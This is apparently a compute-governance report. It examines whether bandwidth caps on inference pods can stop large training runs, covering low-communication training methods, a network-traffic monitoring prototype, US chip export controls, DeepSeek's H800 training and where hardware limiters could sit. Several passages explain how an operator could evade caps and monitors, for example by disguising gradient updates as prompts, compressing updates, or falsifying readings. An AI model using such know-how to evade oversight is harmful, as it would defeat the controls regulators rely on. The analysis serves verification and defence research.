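Lucid's cap alone would not slow the run that Scher and Thiergart want to stop. That run needs 13.1 MB/s per pod, and the cap allows 125 MB/s. By Lucid's own figures, its rack is about 5.6 times as fast as 128 H100s, so it would finish its share of the work sooner and have to exchange updates more often. This raises the requirement to 73 MB/s, which is still well below the cap.

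Random routing would not help either. The pods could send their updates, disguised as answers, to a server that averages them and sends the average back, disguised as prompts. Since every pod needs the same average, it does not matter which pod receives a given piece of it, and f equals 1. Some pieces would reach the same pod twice, but standard coding methods would let each pod rebuild the average from any large enough set of pieces.

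A model that fits in one pod has S = 1, so the term 2(S−1) is zero and the formula gives no bound. At 8 bytes per parameter, the rack's GPU memory can hold a model of up to 1.7 trillion parameters, or 3.8 trillion if the operator also uses CPU memory. At the more usual 16 bytes, these limits are half as high. Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) both fit.

Lucid says the design is not meant to stop training within a single pod. Many pods can also work together to train a model small enough for one pod, so an operator who cannot build a larger model could use thousands of racks to train a smaller one on much more data. Rahman models a run of 10²⁵ operations on groups of chips, each equivalent to at most 16 H100s, and finds that the cheapest hardware costs $12.9 million with 1 Gb/s connections, $30.7 million with 100 Mb/s and $2.79 billion with 10 Mb/s.

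A bandwidth cap would slow training more for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones. Their updates cover all their parameters, but each token uses only a small share of them, so they send more data for the same amount of computing. The model in Lucid's example has 15 parameters for every one that a token uses. With that ratio and the communication savings that Scher and Thiergart assume, the 1 Gb/s cap would slow training about ninefold. A government with enough chips might still accept that slowdown.

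### How pods, models and images change the answer

For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the model's size drops out of the data-parallel calculation. Call the number of parameters P, the tokens a pod processes between exchanges B, and the pod's speed in operations per second R. The pod exchanges 2P bytes each time. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the computing between exchanges lasts 6PB/R seconds, and the pod needs

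2P / (6PB/R) = R / (3B) bytes per second.

Meta's figures for Llama correspond to about 5.1 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and with 131,000 tokens per exchange the formula again gives 131 GB/s. A faster pod sends more training data but also serves more users, so a fixed cap would restrict inference more with each generation of chips. A regulator could raise the cap in line with chip speed without making training any easier.

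Inference traffic depends on the model. A pod that serves a small model reads and writes many more tokens per second than one that serves a large model, so its operator has a reasonable case for a looser cap. The operator could then use the extra bandwidth to train a larger model. To prevent this, the verifier would need evidence of what the pod serves, but one of the main attractions of a bandwidth cap is that it avoids such inspection.

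Among models too large for one pod, a bandwidth cap slows the training of larger models more. A 6-trillion-parameter model, the size that Lucid wants to allow for inference, needs 48 TB of memory for training, so it must be spread across two racks. If it uses 400 billion parameters per token and its layers are as wide as those in Lucid's example, the formula gives a slowdown factor of about 100, or 25 with fourfold compression. This is much less than for the 60-trillion-parameter model, but much more than for a model just small enough to fit in one rack.

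Larger pods make it easier for an operator to train under the cap. If two pods merge, their inference traffic doubles and the cap has to double with it, but the merged pod still exchanges only one gradient per step, so the same training method has twice as much bandwidth available. Larger pods also hold larger models. In Lucid's formula, doubling a pod's memory halves the number of stages and doubles the chance that a message reaches a useful pod, so the slowdown factor falls to about a quarter of its previous value. Pods should therefore be as small as efficient inference permits, and the verifier has to count all the memory and storage inside them. For this reason, Lucid proposes that operators declare local storage and that inspectors check it.

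Image generation can raise the necessary cap more than any of this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured inference traffic on a cluster of four A100s, an older NVIDIA chip. Text stayed far below their 1 MB/s limit. Image generation, at one picture every two seconds, peaked at about 700 KB/s. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. But a pod of 128 chips generating images at the same rate per chip would peak at about 22 MB/s, nearly 180 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

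If Lucid's pods handled only text, a cap of about 100 Mb/s would leave them the same twofold margin. The slowdown factor for the 60-trillion-parameter model would be ten times higher, but the Llama-sized run would take only about six times as long. Slowing that run a hundredfold on Lucid's rack would require a cap of about 6 Mb/s, less than half the bandwidth that Lucid expects for plain text. The operator would have to compress prompts from 32 bits per token to 13 or fewer. This seems achievable, since Scher and Thiergart think text might compress to less than one bit per token. Image and video files are usually compressed already, so pods that handle them would need a looser cap and some other check against training.

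## Can training that communicates less fit under a cap?

Both calculated caps, 1 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s per pod, depend on how much data pods must exchange to train a model together. The best-known method for reducing that amount is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). Ordinary data parallelism averages gradients at every training step. In DiLoCo, all groups of chips start from the same parameters θ and repeat three operations:

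1. Each group trains its own copy of the model on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. These are the local steps.
2. Each group subtracts its new parameters θᵢ from θ. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, which records how far and in which direction the local steps moved that copy. The groups then average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = ((θ − θ₁) + … + (θ − θ_N)) / N.
3. Each group applies Δ to the old shared parameters θ. This outer update uses momentum, which means that it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. The result is the new θ, and the next round begins.

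The pseudo-gradient has one value for every parameter, so an exchange is as large as in ordinary training. But it happens once every H steps, which cuts average traffic H-fold. With P parameters at 2 bytes each and t seconds per step, a pod sends on average

2P / (H × t) bytes per second.

In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, H = 500 reduces the traffic from 131 GB/s to about 262 MB/s. That is still twice the 1 Gb/s cap and about 2,100 times the 1 Mb/s cap.

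The copies drift apart between exchanges, but the drift did little harm in the 2023 tests. Eight groups training a model of 150 million parameters with H = 500 reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means better predictions), compared with 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and computation. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity by 2.9%.

By late 2024, a run called INTELLECT-1 had used the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. INTELLECT-1's servers spent 8.3 minutes exchanging data after every 38 minutes of computing, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026).

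### Smaller updates

The original DiLoCo sends its whole pseudo-gradient at once while the chips wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) split the model into fragments of a few layers and exchanged them at different times. They also let the chips keep training during each exchange and rounded each value in the updates to four bits. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism, while exchanging 11 TB instead of 4,418 TB. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters, the chips needed 1 to 5 Gb/s of bandwidth to spend 95% of their time computing, compared with 300 Gb/s for ordinary training.

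Overlapping communication with computing shortens training a lot on a fairly fast link, but very little under a strict cap. Let C be the computing time between exchanges and T the time one exchange takes under the cap. If the chips wait during the exchange, the slowdown factor is 1 + T/C. If they keep computing, it is T/C, or 1 if T is shorter than C. When T equals C, overlap halves the training time. When T is 100 times C, overlap only reduces the slowdown factor from 101 to 100.

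Under a strict cap, developers can therefore speed up training only by exchanging data less often or compressing it more. There is little evidence that training works well with very long intervals between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart already assume an exchange every 100 steps, and fitting that run under their cap without slowing it down would require an interval of about 10,000 steps. The longest interval in the 2023 tests was 2,000 steps, on a very small model.

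Compression has improved more. Besides quantization, developers use sparsification, which sends only some of the values. SparseLoCo, the method Lidin and colleagues used, divides the update into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each value sent takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position in the block. The total is about 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than 32-bit values and 73 times less than the 16-bit values in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. Each group also keeps what it did not send and adds most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback. When Douillard and colleagues tested sparsification in 2025, it made their model noticeably worse, while rounding to four bits did not. Error feedback is probably a large part of why SparseLoCo does better.

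### Pipelines over slow links

DiLoCo requires every group to hold the whole model, so a model too large for one pod must be split into a pipeline across several. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes SWARM, a 2023 design that runs a pipeline over many scattered machines. SWARM relies on computation growing faster than communication as a model's layers widen. Doubling their width quadruples the computation but only doubles the activations that pass between machines.

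Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, used a pipeline of this kind to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 330 machines over 40 days. Most were consumer GPUs with ordinary internet connections. The pipeline had seven stages, each copied on several machines. Scheduling programs sent each batch of text through available machines, favouring the faster ones. The system compressed activations about a hundredfold with the method of Ramasinghe and colleagues. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small share of their parameters in the background. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

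For a given pod size, wider models are harder to train as a pipeline under a cap. The cap fixes a pod's memory, so if the width of the layers doubles, the pod can hold only a quarter as many. It does the same amount of computation per token but sends twice as much data across each boundary. Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models suit this approach better than smaller ones, because each byte sent supports more computation. But they assume that a machine keeps the same number of layers as those layers get wider, which requires four times the memory whenever the width doubles.

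### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, as the largest training run yet over the internet. The model has 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, trained for 30 local steps between exchanges.

Google has pursued the same methods for a different reason. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stall the entire cluster, and failures become more frequent as clusters grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a version in which each group sends its fragments to a central synchronizer that does not wait for slow or broken groups. Google used it to train a model across four US regions. In a simulation with eight data centers, it needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth instead of 198 Gb/s. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to keep improving low-communication training,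 even if no government imposes a cap.

| Run | Model | Bandwidth | Comparison with conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 Mb/s in, 110 Mb/s out | No matched run. 67.1% on the MMLU knowledge test, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard) | 12 billion parameters | 2–5 Gb/s between regions | In separate tests, 64.1% average accuracy against 64.4% |
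| Pluralis-8B (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 200 Mb/s per machine | Loss within a small margin; 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |

The comparison for Covenant-72B is the weakest of the three. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so comparing the two models' scores tells us little about how much the slow links hurt performance. Low-communication runs can also go badly. Lidin and colleagues also tested Consilience 40B, another model trained over the internet, and it scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25%.

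Covenant-72B's bandwidth figure is also doubtful. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average. But a compressed update for this model is about 2 GB, and each of the 20 participants must download 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The reported time makes sense if the 500 Mb/s limit applied separately to each of a participant's eight GPUs. In that case the run used several times more bandwidth than the table shows.

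Even so, the run supports Scher and Thiergart's guess that developers can combine less frequent exchanges with heavy compression. Covenant-72B's participants processed 11.8 million tokens between exchanges and compressed their updates 73-fold, compared with 13 million tokens and hundredfold compression in that calculation. With Covenant-72B's settings, each pod in the Llama example would send about 20 MB/s. This would fit easily under a 1 Gb/s cap, but a 1 Mb/s cap would slow the run about 160-fold. Incoming traffic would be heavier in Covenant-72B's design, because every participant downloads everyone else's update. Google's synchronizer avoids this by merging the updates and returning one result.

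It is less clear how well these methods work with hundreds of pods. Epoch AI estimates from measurements in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one group to eight does as much harm as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same harm, a cluster of 100,000 chips in 780 pods would need almost four times the computation of an ordinary cluster, on top of any delay from the cap. In the early DiLoCo tests, 64 groups used eight times as much computation as eight groups but only improved perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96.

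By contrast, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found no meaningful loss with eight groups, for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. They acknowledge that Acker and colleagues had found a version of DiLoCo to be worse than ordinary training. None of these experiments used close to 780 groups.

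Epoch AI expects training over the internet to stay behind the frontier this decade because volunteers will struggle to gather enough chips, not because of bandwidth. In late 2025, the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. This gap offers little reassurance about caps, because an operator with thousands of capped pods already has the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers who pool their hardware from large companies that train across several of their own sites. The operator is much more like the companies.

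### An experiment with four GPUs

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether network traffic would reveal a DiLoCo run. They used the four A100 GPUs from their inference measurements, split evenly between two servers joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each server read the network counters and reported them to a central database every 15 seconds.

In the ordinary training runs, all four GPUs shared one model, either Llama 3.1 8B or a small mixture-of-experts model. The servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step, and the traffic between them averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, at least 100,000 times less.

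Sarbakysh and Moskvin then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, with 500 local steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Exchanging only every 500 steps should cut traffic at least 500-fold over the same number of steps, so the two runs were probably not the same length. The link carried almost nothing most of the time, but each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s, which easily triggered the monitoring system's alert for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s. A second alert, for more than 2 GB in an hour, applied whether or not the traffic came in bursts.

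An alert only helps if someone can respond, while a hard limit delays a run even if nobody is watching. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of 1 MB/s and expect it to keep training from finishing in a reasonable time. Based on their own traffic totals, this seems to depend heavily on the training method. At 1 MB/s, 10 TB takes 116 days to send, but the DiLoCo run, which was easy to detect, sent only 100 GB and would have been delayed by about 28 hours.

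The gap between training and inference would also be narrower in a real data center, where pods handle far more requests than the one every two seconds in the inference tests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy 72-GPU pod would produce 1.4 MB/s, which would trigger their own alert. The DiLoCo bursts were still more than 100 times that rate, but a verifier would have to set the threshold for each kind of pod and workload.

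The experiment has other limits. It used four GPUs and a model with 8 billion parameters, far below the scale of a frontier run, and it fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones. Sampling every 15 seconds can miss short bursts. The software monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each server. It also ran on machines controlled by the operator, who could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin present the work as a first prototype and ask others to try to defeat it.

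### Reinforcement learning and light fine-tuning

All these calculations concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and every parameter changes at every step. Developers now also do a great deal of reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the chips' time. According to Epoch AI, the machines that wrote attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. The machines that write attempts can also use parameters that are a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new version.

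Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a cap designed around pretraining may not stop this. They have the same concern about LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a d × d matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices with 2 × d × r values in total, where r is a small number the developer chooses. With d = 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, and r = 16, LoRA trains 1/512 as many values as the full matrix has.

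One reply is that reinforcement learning still has to send new parameters to every pod that writes attempts. How much this matters depends on the cap and on whether the developer uses LoRA:

| Update sent to a pod | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, 32-billion-parameter model | 64 GB | 8.5 minutes | 6 days |
| All parameters, Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 75 days |
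| LoRA, Llama 3.1 405B | about 1.6 GB | 13 seconds | 3.5 hours |

The 1 Mb/s cap would make full updates very slow, while the 1 Gb/s cap would hardly slow them. LoRA updates could fit under either cap if a few hours between updates is acceptable.

The one-way fast periods for loading models are a further weakness. They hinder shared pretraining, but they suit reinforcement learning. A pod that generates attempts receives parameters and sends back only text, so it needs fast transfer in only one direction. The fast channel that accepts only approved models would be safer, because every training update creates a new model that nobody has approved.

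A second reply is that some pods still have to do the training. If one pod of 128 chips does all of it, at INTELLECT-2's ratio it can keep about 512 other chips busy writing attempts. An operator using tens of thousands of chips would need many training pods, which would have to exchange gradients under the cap. This reply is reasonable for full training but doesn't work for LoRA, whose gradients are as small as its updates. The ratio could also rise if tasks require longer attempts.

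Both methods also start from a pretrained model, so a cap that stops new pretraining leaves operators with the models they already have. Whether that restricts them enough depends on how much reinforcement learning can add to those models, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave to future work. A regulator worried about possible gains from reinforcement learning would need measures that do not rely on network traffic. Rahman recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protection, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory and computing power.

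Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, LoRA or the newer compressed versions of DiLoCo, and they had no traffic data from a commercial inference service. The most urgent test is of reinforcement learning with LoRA under a hard limit, because the arithmetic suggests that even the strictest proposed cap would barely slow it.

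## What happened when the US capped chip interconnect speed?

The US restricted exports of AI chips by link speed once, between October 2022 and November 2023. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at the same time:

- Its inputs and outputs could carry at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions but not connections to memory.
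- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation, came to at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches this figure exactly.

BIS planned to refuse most export license applications because it wanted to deny China computing power for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The 600 GB/s limit matched the NVLink speed of the A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip until that year.

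A manufacturer could escape the rule by lowering either number. NVIDIA lowered the link speed and kept the chips' AI processing speed the same. It sold China the A800, an A100 with slower links, and then the H800, an H100 with 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 900. The H800's PCIe connection to the rest of its server also counted towards the limit and added about 128 GB/s, both directions combined, for a total of about 528 GB/s.

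| Chip | NVLink, both directions | Processing score (second condition) | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | about 15,800 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | about 15,800 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | Allowed until April 2025, then by licence |
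| H200 | 900 GB/s | about 15,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The rule limited how fast data could leave each chip, but not how many chips an operator could connect. It also did not cover network cards or switches.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped the limit

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the link-speed condition from the rule. It kept the threshold of 4,800 but renamed the measure total processing performance. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Exporters of somewhat weaker data-center chips had to notify BIS, which could then require a licence.

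The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), announced that "interconnect bandwidth" would no longer be a criterion. It cited public comments, recent technical developments and an analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. The new rule is slightly unclear on this point, because BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate condition, but the new text does not contain it.

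The density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones, a practice that an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called "chiplet workarounds". The old rule had allowed this because it didn't limit the links of chips scoring below 4,800. BIS could have prevented it by limiting those links, but it restricted more chips instead.

The A800 and H800 both scored above 4,800, so the new rule covered them. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy H800s for nearly seven months, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

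### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

The best-documented training run on H800s produced DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight (DeepSeek, 2024). Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. That cost excludes earlier research and experiments.

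Communication between chips was a serious problem. Each of the model's mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts to choose from, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of these experts, usually on several different servers. DeepSeek estimated that the resulting traffic would take about as long as the computation.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic between servers in several ways. Within a server, NVLink could carry about 160 GB/s in one direction, while each network card could carry 50 GB/s. If a token needed several experts on the same server, the sending chip therefore sent it over the network once, and NVLink carried it to the right chips. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. If experts were chosen at random, a token's eight experts would be spread across 5.3 of the eight servers on average, so the restriction cut this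 traffic by about a quarter on average and by half in the worst case. Rounding activations to eight bits before sending them to the experts halved the size of those messages.

DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe. It feeds batches of text into the pipeline from both ends, so a chip can compute on one batch while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek reported that DualPipe could completely hide both the expert traffic and the pipeline traffic behind computation. The method requires two copies of the parameters, but the extra memory was manageable because each chip held only a small share of the experts.

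The communication also used up part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processor units, or about 15%, to move data between the network cards and NVLink and to combine results, so those units could not help with the model's calculations. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for this work.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, adds that they avoided tensor parallelism during training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower NVLink. It also reports that the training run reached 39% to 44% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations.

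DeepSeek's training speed per chip was close to what developers achieve on unrestricted chips. It got about 340 trillion useful operations per second from each H800, counting six operations per active parameter per token. By the same count, Meta got about 400 trillion from each H100 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication at 8-bit precision, which can run twice as fast as the 16-bit precision Meta used, so it used a smaller share of its chips' peak speed than Meta did. Some of that shortfall comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, which needs more communication on any chip. Without a matching run on H100s, nobody can tell how much the H800's slower links reduced training speed.

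### The cap was high and slowed the wrong links

The 2022 limit failed to do what BIS wanted, since chips that complied could still train advanced models. Its failure is much weaker evidence against the caps that researchers have proposed to stop frontier training, because those caps are far lower. The H800's 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth is hundreds of times the 1 GB/s that CNAS discusses. A server with eight H800s could also send 400 GB/s to other servers through its network cards. That is 3,200 times the limit Lucid proposes for a whole rack of 72 chips, and over three million times Scher and Thiergart's cap for a pod of 128.

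The 2022 US rule also affected different links from the ones these proposals target. It led NVIDIA to slow NVLink, which connects the chips inside each server, whereas the proposals would limit links between pods. The network between servers stayed as fast as before. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes the eight 400 Gb/s network cards in each of DeepSeek's servers as compensation for the slower NVLink. However, NVIDIA's standard H100 server has the same number of cards at the same speed, so DeepSeek had as much bandwidth between servers as an American developer with H100s.

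The capped NVLink connections do not seem to have been the bottleneck for expert traffic. NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as a network card, so it could pass each arriving token to an average of 3.2 experts in the time the card took to receive the next one. With eight experts spread over four servers, a token needs only two per server on average. DeepSeek calculated that it could have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time. Faster NVLink would have made tensor parallelism more attractive but would have done little to speed up the expert traffic. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers mainly because of the speed of the network cards, which the export rule did not restrict.

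A much lower cap on all of a chip's links would also slow inference, which needs fast links within a group. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that the model could in theory write at most 67 tokens per second for one user if its experts communicate through 400 Gb/s network cards, and about 1,200 on an NVIDIA rack with 900 GB/s of NVLink in each direction. A regulator who wants to slow training but preserve inference would therefore do better to cap the links that leave a pod.

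DeepSeek's work suggests that developers will redesign their models and software around a slow link. Each of its measures cut traffic roughly in half, but together they would not have been nearly enough under a cap of 1 Gb/s per pod. Low-communication training can cut traffic far more, so a regulator should not set a cap by measuring how today's software performs under it.

The link-speed limit also did not determine the size of DeepSeek's cluster. Each server had eight network cards, each on a separate two-tier network of 64-port switches. Each network could connect 2,048 cards, so the design could have held 16,384 GPUs. DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek does not name the constraints, but restrictions on buying chips are a likelier explanation than slower NVLink.

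### Full-speed links return

Once the export rules no longer limited link speed, NVIDIA designed its next chip for China, the H20, with the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth but much less processing power than the H800. Its total processing performance of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which the notification rule could apply, and its performance density of about 2.9 was below the 3.2 at which the rule could cover chips with lower total performance.

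The H20 is slow at pretraining but good at inference, where fast memory matters more than processing power. IFP rated it 20% faster than the H100 for inference and pointed out that developers now use inference to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning. In April 2025, IFP urged the government to stop a pending order of about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion.

IFP argued that the order would probably break a separate rule against exporting many kinds of chip to China for use in a "supercomputer". The regulations define this as a system with a processing speed of at least 100 PFLOP/s at 64-bit precision or 200 PFLOP/s at 32-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP estimated the limit at about 2,700 H20s. An H800 is 6.7 times as fast, so the limit would be about 400 H800s. IFP thinks DeepSeek's cluster probably broke the rule too.

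The supercomputer rule is the closest thing in US export law to a cluster-size limit, but it depends on exporters knowing what their customers will build, not on controls in the network. Its definition of a supercomputer also has no threshold for link speed, so an operator could try to avoid the rule by spreading one cluster over a larger space.

Shortly after IFP published its argument, NVIDIA told investors that the government had informed it on 9 April that H20 sales to China would need a licence. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again, but through a notice to one company rather than a published rule. The government began granting H20 licences that August.

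The same month, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The US would sell China only chips at most slightly better than the best ones China could make in quantity. The comparison would use total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, all of which the letter describes as metrics that BIS "already uses". That overstated BIS's use of interconnect speed, since BIS had dropped its main published threshold for it two years earlier.

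The letter gives no figure for interconnect speed. Such a threshold would rise whenever Chinese manufacturers improved their own links, and it would do little to stop large training runs. Moolenaar's other proposal, to cap China's total computing power at 10% of America's, is closer to a compute limit, but it would work by restricting chip sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose different criteria in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions. Sales to China must also meet other requirements, including a cap on each product's total processing performance sold there at half the amount sold to American customers.

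There is no ceiling on link speed. The H200's NVLink runs at 900 GB/s, 50% above the threshold that BIS set in 2022 and more than twice the speed of the H800's. The exporter must still declare the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must confirm that it is no higher than declared. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch. BIS could use the same procedure to enforce a future cap on chip links, but a test before export cannot show how many chips the buyer later connects.

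### Switches and other network equipment

As of December 2026, no published US rule appears to cap the speed of an AI chip's links or the size of the network a buyer may build. The chip rules still contain one link-speed threshold, 150 GB/s. Chips that meet it fall into a broad category of less sensitive chips that need licences for countries such as Iran and North Korea, and that the supercomputer rule also covers. The threshold makes no difference to data-center AI chips, which are all in this category anyway because they can perform 8 trillion operations per second.

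An older export classification, 4A003.g, does cover network equipment if it is specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s (16 Gb/s) in one direction. One port on DeepSeek's switches runs at 400 Gb/s. On speed alone, the classification would include every switch in a modern AI cluster. But it exempts passive equipment, internal connections such as backplanes, and "network access controllers", a term that seems to include ordinary network cards.

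4A003.g probably does not cover ordinary Ethernet switches either. When a company asked in 2023 whether the new chip controls could apply to routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not meant to include telecommunications equipment and would not classify a router or switch in Category 4, the part of the control list that contains 4A003.g. It is less clear whether InfiniBand switches are covered, because their main purpose is to join computers into clusters. DeepSeek obtained enough of them for its 2,048 chips, but its papers do not mention whether the supplier needed a licence. Even where 4A003.g applies, it only requires the exporter to get a licence for the sale and does not limit how many chips the buyer may connect.

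## Should a limit sit in the chip, the network card or the switch?

Limiting a cluster after it is sold requires a device in the data center to block or slow the traffic between chips. That device could be the chip, the network card, the packet switch, or a separate limiter where cables leave a pod.

A simple rule that no more than 72 chips may exchange data at full speed is enough to compare the three locations. NVIDIA's and AMD's current racks hold exactly 72. Oracle connects NVIDIA's racks by Ethernet into clusters that can include hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Oracle Integrates NVIDIA and Google AI Accelerators*. In those clusters, the rule would restrict the Ethernet between racks but not the NVLink within them.

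The rule also has to define full speed. US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025, required cloud providers to report very powerful clusters with networking above 100 Gb/s, as Ansari notes. That threshold may be sensible for reporting, but it is 100 times the 1 Gb/s that Lucid Computing would allow a whole rack. The examples below use Lucid's figure.

Much of the necessary technology already exists, because cloud companies rent parts of a cluster to customers who must not reach one another's data. But this technology protects the operator from its customers, whereas a compute limit has to restrain the operator, who administers all of the technology today.

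### In the chip

In NVIDIA's rack, a GPU's NVLink ports lead only to the rack's own switches. Data for other racks leaves through the GPU's connections to the rest of its server, such as PCIe. A chip could therefore implement the 72-chip rule by capping those connections and leaving NVLink at full speed. It could not verify by itself that only 72 GPUs are connected, because a link port provides no independent evidence of how many GPUs are on the other side of a switch.

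Manufacturers can fix link speeds before a sale, as NVIDIA did with the H800. A regulator would need an additional mechanism to adjust a limit later. H100s already have counters for NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, and Ansari describes a proposal to add logic that would hold each counter below a licensed maximum. NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of three on-chip metering designs if the owner is trying to cheat.

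NVIDIA signs the firmware that its GPUs run, so the operator has less control over the chip than over any other part of the network. A firmware update might add a limit to some installed chips, but the operator decides when to install updates and could refuse it. A limit that needs new circuits would require new chips.

A cap at the chip would also limit traffic that never leaves the pod. In Lucid's example rack, 17 of the 30.5 TB of memory belongs to the CPUs, and the GPUs reach it through the server connections that the chip would cap. Dividing a 1 Gb/s limit among 72 GPUs would leave each with 14 Mb/s, which would make that memory nearly useless to them. If the chip exempts memory traffic, the server's CPU can forward the data to the network, outside the chip's control.

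*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of limit inside the chip. It is meant to slow an AI system that may be acting dangerously without shutting the chip down. The proposed circuits restrict the chip's access to its own fast memory, including the L2 cache, which all of its cores share.

In simulations of an A100 running calculations typical of models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its size reduced the speed of processing prompts by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing of answers instead. The circuits are tiny, and the chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Software on the chip can't change the setting because the circuits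 have no software interface. A trusted authority could trigger them with a cryptographically signed command.

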